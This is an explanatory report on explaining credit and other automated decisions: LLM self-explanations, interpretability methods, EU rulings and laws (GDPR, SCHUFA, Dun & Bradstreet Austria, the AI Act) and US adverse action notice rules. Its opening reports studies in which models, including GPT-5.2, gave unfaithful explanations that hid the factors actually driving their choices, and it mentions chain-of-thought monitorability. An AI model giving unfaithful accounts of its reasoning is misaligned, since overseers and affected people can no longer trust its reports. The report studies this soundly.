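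Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

The observers in this study were LLMs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

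For loans, the evidence is weaker. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small LLMs whether each of 12 numerical features would have a positive, neutral or negative effect on predicted repayment. They then used SHAP values to find the direction of each feature's effect on the models' own predictions. The replies matched the SHAP directions for 25% to 67% of the features, compared with 33% expected from guessing. However, the prompt asked about each feature's effect on "the classification task", so the replies may have been beliefs about borrowers rather than attempts at self-description. The models also predicted repayment poorly, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67.

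*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a related study of three models, calls such explanations "unverified rationales" and treats them as claims to check. That is sensible, but the companies that make the models give outsiders little help with the checking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

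### Changing the prompt

One way to check such claims without relying on the model's own explanation is to change the input and see how the output changes. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts counterfactual explanations to LLMs. The ordinary method needs changes because an LLM's output is a whole text rather than a number, word order in the input matters, a phrase can be removed or replaced in many ways, and the same prompt can produce different outputs.

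They solve the first problem by adding a classifier that checks the output for a property such as toxicity, and treating the LLM and the classifier as one system. To handle the varying outputs, they measure how a change to the prompt affects the distribution of results. Suppose an LLM approves an applicant in 30 runs out of 100, and in 70 when the lender masks a sentence about a divorce. The sentence clearly affects the decision, whatever reasons the model gives. This is an ordinary post-hoc method and fits the survey's scheme.

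### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations. Researchers examine the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, and try to find out what they represent and how they affect the output.

Karvonen and Marks used it to remove the bias that had not shown up in the models' reasoning. They took the average activations for texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction u that tracks race. If v is the list of activations for a new résumé, v·u measures where the résumé lies along that direction. They then replaced v with

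v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 along this direction and the other averages 1, every résumé gets the value 2. The researchers made this change in every layer while the model was running.

In tests on models with public parameters, gaps of up to 11% in interview rates fell below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The change also worked when the résumés gave no explicit sign of race but listed a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a predominantly white one, such as Emory. The researchers had found the direction using separate texts about race, so this result suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, although a college can also signal prestige or region.

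Mechanistic interpretability fits neither side of the survey's division between transparent models and post-hoc explanations well. It is post-hoc in that researchers apply it to a trained model with special tools. But it studies the model's calculation itself, which is the aim of transparency, whereas LIME and SHAP can work from inputs and outputs alone. Lipton had this overlap in mind when he called the division "not absolute". Karvonen and Marks's method also changes the model, so it can test a claim about what matters inside the network, which a description can't do.

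The survey's second classification, for deep learning, comes closer because it has separate headings for a network's processing and its contents. The survey compares these to a program's execution trace and data structures, and includes early work on finding which concepts the units of an image network detect. Mechanistic interpretability covers both, since it studies what the activations represent and how they lead to the output.

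A network that researchers understood completely in this way would arguably be transparent to them. Current work is far from that, and its results may be of little use to an applicant. Goethals and colleagues point out that such methods require deep technical expertise, are hard to transfer between network designs, and may not produce anything the people concerned can interpret. They also require access to the network's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes a speculative tool that would let a recruiter compare two matched résumés and trace how a name or gender affects the recommendation inside the model.

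### Attempts to revise the classification

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models*, keep the basic division but split the transparent side in two. *Inherently* interpretable models, such as small trees, are understandable without special effort. *Ante-hoc* methods build explanations into a model that would otherwise be a black box. A concept bottleneck model, for example, learns to recognise concepts that people can name and bases its prediction on them. The bird-recognition network that Rudin describes would fit the ante-hoc category much better than it fits the survey's table. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that building in explanations can reduce accuracy.

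Mumuni and Mumuni also review methods for explaining LLMs and methods that use LLMs to explain other models. Their review can therefore accommodate the chain in the loan example, but a lender can't tell from a list of methods whether the final wording is faithful to the first model.

Graziani and colleagues tried to fix the vocabulary instead. In 2021 they brought together 18 experts from technical and social disciplines, because earlier classifications had ignored how regulators, philosophers and sociologists use the terms. Their definition of transparency is stricter than the survey's. It requires that people know the role of a model's parts and its overall behaviour, and that a human user can simulate the model. A regression with 200 obscure features would therefore not count as transparent.

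Goethals and colleagues sort most of the field into four groups by what a method examines or produces: methods that build interpretable models, study the inner workings of complex ones, identify the features that affect a model's scores, or find the parts of an input that lead to a particular behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability belongs in the second group, SHAP in the third and counterfactuals in the fourth, so this scheme separates methods that the survey groups as "feature relevance". It still covers only the AI system, so a lender would need something like Darapaneni and colleagues' record to account for the cut-off and the loan officer's review.

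## What explanations does European law require?

Three European laws bear on the refused applicant's request for an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers most organisations that process personal data. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers lenders, and the AI Act of 2024 covers companies that build or use AI systems. As regulations, the GDPR and the AI Act apply directly in every EU member state, whereas the directive requires each state to pass its own laws.

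### The wording of the GDPR

Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR all entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and to information about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how the data is processed, must provide this information.

The articles apply at different times. Article 13 requires the lender to provide the information, without being asked, when the applicant enters an income of 30 thousand euros on the lender's form. Article 14 imposes a similar duty for data from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau's record of two missed payments. The lender might not have calculated a score by then, in which case it can only describe how it will decide. Article 15 gives the applicant a right of access, which they can use after the refusal.

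Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For Article 22 decisions, Articles 13 to 15 require information about the logic involved. They require it "at least in those cases", which leaves open whether they also require it for other automated decisions.

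Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, but Recital 71 lists the same safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". One of its examples of an automated decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Recitals form the preamble of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no obligations by themselves.

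### The dispute over a right to explanation

Legal scholars disagreed about whether these provisions create a right to explanation. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the provisions do not. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision after the fact. In their view, only Recital 71 provided for the second kind of explanation. The European Parliament had wanted to put it in a binding article, but the final text left it in the recital, which suggested a deliberate choice.

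Wachter and her co-authors also argued from the wording. Articles 13 and 14 require information before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so it too seemed to concern future decisions. On this reading, the applicant could find out that the lender's model uses income and missed payments, but not why it returned 0.21 for them. They called this a limited "right to be informed".

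Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, also from 2017. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to its recipient and helps them exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and particular explanations are so easy to separate. Anyone who has the weights of the lender's logistic regression and the applicant's three features can calculate the 0.21. A complete account of the system would therefore also explain the decision, at least to someone who can follow it.

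Even if Selbst and Powles were correct, the right to an explanation covered only certain automated decisions. A lender could argue that a person had made the decision, or that the company that calculated the score had not made a decision. The EU's highest court ruled on the second argument before it considered what an explanation must contain.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay and passes them to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

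OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU gives national courts binding interpretations of EU law, and according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this case was its first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

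The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, divides Article 22 into three conditions:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
2. *It must rest solely on automated processing.* All parties agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate aspects of a person, and the German court had described the scoring as automated.
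3. *It must have legal or similarly significant effects.* The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

The CJEU held that a credit agency's score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored. The practical argument was that people otherwise couldn't get the score explained. SCHUFA, the credit agency in the case, wouldn't have to explain it because it hadn't made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because banks generally don't have the information.

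The judgment also affects whether such scoring is lawful. Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis for an exception, a provision of German data protection law. The court seriously doubted that this provision was sufficient, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

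The judgment gives no threshold for how strongly a bank must rely on a score. It also concerns a score that one company passes to another. The argument about a gap is weaker if the lender calculates the 0.21 itself and a loan officer makes the decision, because the lender then has all the information. But if the officer confirms every refusal within seconds, the score determines the result as much as SCHUFA's did, and a court might well treat it the same way.

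### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile operator refused a customer known as CK a phone contract for 10 euros a month because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court and claimed that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more.

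Dun & Bradstreet lost in October 2019. The court found that the company hadn't told CK enough for her to understand how it had arrived at her score. Its explanation had included a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected CK's application for enforcement. The city considered the duty fulfilled, although the company had provided nothing new since the ruling.

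CK then went to the Vienna administrative court, which had to determine exactly what information the company was required to give her. The court appointed an expert, who proposed a minimum list: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answers. She had reason to check them, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her showed a very good credit standing, but the operator had refused her a 10-euro contract based on the company's real profile.

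The Vienna court asked the CJEU what counts as meaningful information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU first compared the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" emphasise usefulness, the Romanian word relevance, and the Spanish and Polish words importance, while the German and English words can also suggest that the information is understandable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They also read "logic" broadly, partly because the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles".

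The CJEU based its answer on the purpose of the right. People need the information to express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. With support from Recital 71, the court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. This decides the earlier dispute largely in favour of Selbst and Powles. The right is still limited to automated decisions under Article 22, as Wachter and her co-authors argued, although SCHUFA had already made that scope wider than many lenders expected.

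The judgment sets out what the explanation must be like:

- The controller must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to get the result.
- The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used.
- The explanation must be concise, easily accessible and intelligible. A complex mathematical formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
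- The complexity of the system is no excuse for failing to explain it.

For profiling, the CJEU added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in 2017. The lender in the running example might write that it used the applicant's income, missed payments and years at the address. It might add that the applicant would still have been refused with one missed payment instead of two, but would have received the loan with none.

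That letter would be true, but so would one that mentioned only that an income of 62,500 euros would have been enough. The judgment doesn't specify which variations a controller must mention or how many. Since the explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, a court could object to a letter that leaves out the missed payments, especially if they might be another person's, recorded by mistake.

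The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet had described a calculation with equal weights that apparently didn't produce the result the operator received. If the Vienna court confirms this, the company must explain the difference between the two results. CK can also use other parts of the right of access to obtain the real profile and check the underlying data. The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's proposal to let her verify the calculation against other people's scores.

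The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is less precise than the judgment in places. It mentions that an algorithm alone is insufficient but omits that a detailed description of every step is also insufficient, which matters to a lender that plans to send applicants a long printout. It also says that information about how different data would have changed the result "could in particular be appropriate", while the judgment leaves the Vienna court to decide whether this is enough. But the press release adds that people must understand *how* the controller used their data. The English text of the judgment mentions only *which* data at that point, though a description of the procedure would have to cover both.

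National courts had often required less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes rulings by the Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court that required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors, not how these affected the individual. The Advocate General who advised the CJEU in *SCHUFA* had wanted both the general weights and the reasons for the particular result. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, general weights alone look insufficient, because the right extends to the result of the decision.

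### Trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a credit model could easily qualify. An Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data when giving access would endanger a business or trade secret.

The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides whether the person may see all of the information or only part of it, but the person should not be left with nothing.

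SCHUFA could therefore no longer simply invoke secrecy, as it did with OQ. Neutral officials can also compare the explanation with the actual model, which the applicant usually can't do. But this works only if someone complains and the authority has the expertise to assess the model. It can also be slow. The CJEU ruled in CK's case more than five years after an Austrian court had ruled in her favour.

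### Consumer credit

The Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold than the GDPR. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can demand human intervention from the lender if their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if it doesn't rest solely on that processing. The consumer can then obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, express their point of view, and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

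If a loan officer read the applicant's whole file and used the score of 0.21 as one factor among several, the GDPR's right to an explanation might not apply, but the directive's right to one would. The lender must provide the explanation if the applicant asks for it, even if a credit agency calculated the score. This could bring back the problem the CJEU identified in SCHUFA, because a lender can't explain a score if it doesn't know how the agency calculated it. Lenders will probably have to require this information in their contracts with agencies.

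The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. Górski finds these terms vague and lists possible readings, from a bare statement that the lender used an AI system to formulas showing how the model transformed the inputs. He suggests using the similarly worded GDPR as a guide. If courts do, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* rules out both extremes, because a bare statement does not describe the procedure and most consumers would not understand complex formulas.

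The directive also limits what lenders may consider. Under Article 18(3), the assessment must use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. Income and missed payments clearly fit this description. Three years at the same address is harder to defend as a financial circumstance, even if it improves the predictions, so an explanation that lists the inputs could give the applicant a reason to object.

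*Directive 2023/2225* (EU Monitor, 2023) required member states to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. In December 2026, the right is only weeks old. Applicants have to rely on the national rules because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country where those rules are late, applicants might have only the GDPR to rely on.

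### The AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system or have it developed under their own name, from *deployers*, who use one in their work. A lender that buys a scoring system is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Some listed systems are not considered high-risk if they pose no significant risk, but systems that profile people, as credit scoring does, always are.

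Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that describe, for example, the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, the features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer's staff should be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it automatically, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

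Górski points out that these articles concern the relationship between provider and deployer, so they give the applicant no explanation. They could still help indirectly, since a loan officer who can't interpret a score can hardly explain it to anyone else.

Article 86 of the Act is meant for people like the applicant. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, which could include the lender's cut-off or the officer's own reasons. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a person plays a real part.

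However, Article 86 applies "only to the extent" that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive takes its place. That is probably right for an ordinary consumer loan, but too broad. The directive doesn't protect a self-employed person who borrows for their business, and it may not cover a phone contract like CK's. If the operator's staff had used her score as one factor among several, the GDPR might not have entitled her to an explanation either, but Article 86 could have.

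Agent Liability EU's guide for deployers, *EU AI Act Article 86*, makes the opposite mistake by describing the right as cumulative with Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 adds no further right where the GDPR already entitles someone to the same explanation.

### The postponement of 2026

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It postpones the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the necessary authorities. The rules will now apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. For high-risk systems that fall under EU product safety law, such as those in medical devices, the rules will apply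 from 2 August 2028.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is postponed. A lender could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet cover credit scoring. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, but the lender has the better argument, because a right that depends on a legal category is hard to enforce before the category applies.

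The AI Omnibus contains a second obstacle. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. "Operators" includes deployers, and the exemption covers the whole regulation except its prohibitions, so it appears to cover Article 86 too. If the lender puts its random forest into service in November 2027 and does not change the design significantly, it could refuse applicants for years without owing them an explanation under the AI Act. Whether retraining the forest on new borrowers counts as a significant change may be disputed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

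The AI Omnibus doesn't change the GDPR. The European Commission published it in November 2025 as part of a larger package, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Another part of the package proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from special rules on using personal data to detect bias and to test systems under supervision. The postponement therefore doesn't reduce the rights that OQ and CK relied on.

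### The duties in December 2026

| Provision | Trigger | Who owes what to whom | Status for credit in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | A controller obtains personal data for a solely automated decision with significant effects | The controller informs the person without a request | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks about such a decision | The controller, which can be a credit agency, explains it to the person | Applies |
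| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer asks, and the credit assessment involved automated processing | The lender explains the assessment to the consumer | Applies through national law |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A provider supplies a high-risk system | The provider informs the deployer | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A provider supplies a high-risk system | The provider makes oversight by the deployer's staff possible | From 2 December 2027 |
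| AI Act, Article 86 | A person asks about a decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III | The deployer explains the decision to the person | In force, but probably without effect yet |

None of these provisions prescribes a kind of model. Recital 71 of the GDPR calls for "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures", and the German law on scoring requires a scientifically recognised method, but a logistic regression and a random forest could both meet these standards. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the operation of high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid, so the model itself doesn't have to be transparent in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' sense. The AI Omnibus also lists the technologies that bodies certifying high-risk systems may have to assess, ranging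 from expert systems with hand-written rules to generative AI.

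## How do US lenders give reasons for refusing credit?

US law requires less explanation than the European courts do, but it specifies the form more precisely. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a short list of reasons. This requirement is about fifty years old and was written for decisions made by loan officers or with paper scorecards, before models such as random forests existed.

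Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes this requirement as meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their record or correct errors in it.

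The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has administered since 2011. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an *adverse action notice*, which either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Regulation B requires the "principal" reasons, and a lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failed score, such as "You scored 0.21 and needed 0.5."

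### What counts as a reason

The official commentary on these rules, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Four is therefore the practical limit. For an application that a model has scored, the commentary adds:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
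- The lender must name the real factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The example is "age of automobile".
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The refused applicant might therefore get a letter that lists missed payments, income and length of residence. The lender would not have to say how much each factor mattered or what would have led to a loan.

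If an application goes through both credit scoring and a loan officer's review, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses credit, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score falls in a grey area and the officer refuses after reading the file, the reasons must come from both stages.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain only the score. Under the CFPB commentary, the lender must still give the reasons for its refusal.

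### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders who use such algorithms must still give applicants accurate and specific reasons. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the Bureau's sample form, which lists common reasons to tick. According to *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for checking the claims of AI agents, a ticked box can't replace the actual reason under this second circular.

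The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The Bureau gave general reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025): it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced compliance costs, it was cutting back enforcement, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It did not single out either circular's reading of the Act, and it called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

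Lenders still have this duty, because the circulars only interpreted it. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal changed neither the Act nor the official commentary. An article that cites the circulars as current guidance is out of date, but the commentary's requirement that reasons be accurate leads to much the same conclusion. The withdrawal has probably changed the risk that the Bureau will act against a lender whose notices are vague.

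In April 2026 the Bureau also amended Regulation B but left the duty to give reasons unchanged. The final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), covers disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

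The change on disparate impact still affects what an applicant can do with a reason. A disparate-impact claim challenges a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without a good justification. For example, counting years at the same address might work against one ethnic group. A notice with "length of residence" as the reason could once have led an applicant to bring such a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the amended regulation provides that the Act doesn't allow it. The Supreme Court has accepted these claims under the Fair Housing Act, so some mortgage applicants may have another route. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the amendments on 29 October.

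Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### Ranking the reasons for a logistic model

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method that produces "substantially similar" results to either is also acceptable.

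Suppose a US lender uses the logistic regression from the earlier sections, with income in thousands of dollars. The shortfall on each factor is

weight × (reference value − applicant's value)

The table compares the refused applicant, x = (30, 2, 3), with two reference applicants, who both have no missed payments and eight years at the address:

| Factor | Shortfall if the reference income is 50 | Shortfall if the reference income is 80 |
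|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 | 0.04 × 50 = 2.0 |
| Missed payments | −0.9 × (0 − 2) = 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Years at address | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 3.1 | 4.3 |

The top-ranked factor is missed payments against one reference and income against the other. The model is fully transparent, but its equation doesn't determine which reference to use.

Both references are unusually good applicants, with repayment probabilities of 0.86 and 0.95. The commentary's first method compares the applicant with people who just pass instead, but this doesn't completely settle which reason comes first. Two lenders could follow that method with this same formula and still give the applicant different leading reasons, because they attract different customers. Suppose people who just pass at the first lender have an average income of 35, 0.8 missed payments and four years at the address,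 while those at the second have an average income of 55, 1.5 missed payments and two years. Both averages are almost exactly at the pass mark, with log-odds of 0.08 and 0.05. At the first lender, the applicant's shortfall is 1.08 for missed payments and 0.2 for income, so missed payments are the leading reason. At the second, the shortfalls are 0.45 and 1.0, so the leading reason is income.

If the features are independent, the commentary's second method gives this model's SHAP values with the sign reversed. Income then can't be a reason for refusing anyone who earns more than the average applicant.

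With three factors and room for four reasons, the lender could avoid most of the problem by listing every factor on which the applicant fell short. If the model had 200 engineered features, the lender would first have to combine them into groups that an applicant can recognise, such as "payment history", and would still have to leave out most of the features.

### Reasons from tree ensembles

A tree ensemble has no fixed weight per factor, so the lender can't calculate each factor's contribution by subtraction. Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a replacement, baseline Shapley, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), and the bank later filed a patent application for the method. Like SHAP, baseline Shapley averages each factor's effect over the different orders in which factors can be switched, but it switches them from one approved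 profile's values to the applicant's instead of averaging over many borrowers. The lender gives the factors with the largest contributions as its reasons.

For the logistic model, this gives exactly the shortfalls in the table above, because the order doesn't affect a plain sum. In an ensemble, the order can matter a lot.

In the researchers' demonstration, the lender declines anyone whose probability of default exceeds 0.25. They compared a declined applicant, whose probability was 0.294, with an approved profile built from the 75th percentile of each predictor, whose probability was 0.016. Credit age accounted for 59% of the gap, and the number of recent inquiries was the other important factor. The gap is about 3.24 in log-odds, but the applicant missed the cut-off by only 0.22. About 93% of the gap lies between the cut-off and the approved profile, so the stated reasons mostly explain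 why the applicant falls short of that profile.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving them, and applicants need to know what separates them from the standard they failed to meet. The commentary's first method also uses people who barely passed. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although the demonstration didn't use one.

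Ordinary SHAP software also raises problems for notices. For example, a notice based on the conditional version of SHAP could name a feature that the model ignores, which the commentary forbids.

The other problem is that a group's score can depend on whether the lender groups features before or after applying SHAP. Suppose a forest raises the log-odds of default by 1.2 only if an applicant has a high card balance, a low card limit and a missed payment. SHAP divides this equally among the three features, 0.4 each. If the lender then adds up the two card features, "use of credit" gets 0.8 and "payment history" gets 0.4. If it treats the card features as one factor from the start, each factor gets 0.6. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) warn in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that lenders can't in general get reasons for groups by adding up the output of TreeSHAP.

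### How often the leading reason changes

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of reference group matters. They simulated credit records, trained boosted trees on them, and explained the refusals of 400 applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant with two groups of 50 people who had narrowly passed. One group was a random sample, and the other was made up of the people the trees treated as most similar to the applicant.

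The switch changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. When the researchers instead kept the references fixed and replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. For these applicants, the choice of reference affected the leading reason far more than errors in the model did.

One applicant, whom the researchers picked because the change was so large, had a recent serious payment problem and was using 53% of the available card limit:

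| Factor | Contribution, random sample | Contribution, similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Use of card credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Whole gap, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

All the similar people had payment problems too, so payment problems explained less of the gap. However, these people used only 27% of their card limits on average, while the applicant used 53%. The random sample also averaged 53%, so card use explained almost nothing in that comparison.

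The random sample is closer to the commentary, which refers to the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. The other method's results are hard to call "substantially similar" when nearly a third of the leading reasons differ, although a notice with four reasons would often include the leading reason from each method. The figures come from simulated applicants, and real portfolios could be more or less sensitive.

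The credit-file row shows that these notices can also mislead applicants about why a factor counted against them. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the file was the second-largest reason when the applicant was compared with the random sample. The researchers had built the simulation so that an older file raises the risk when card use is high. A lender could lawfully write "length of credit history" without further explanation, and almost any reader would think the history was too short.

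Even after choosing a reference, lenders have to decide how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally between credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit bureau had recorded the card balance wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

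Ranking factors by what happens when each one is corrected alone would fix this example but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against the Shapley ranking in some cases but don't supply a rule to replace it.

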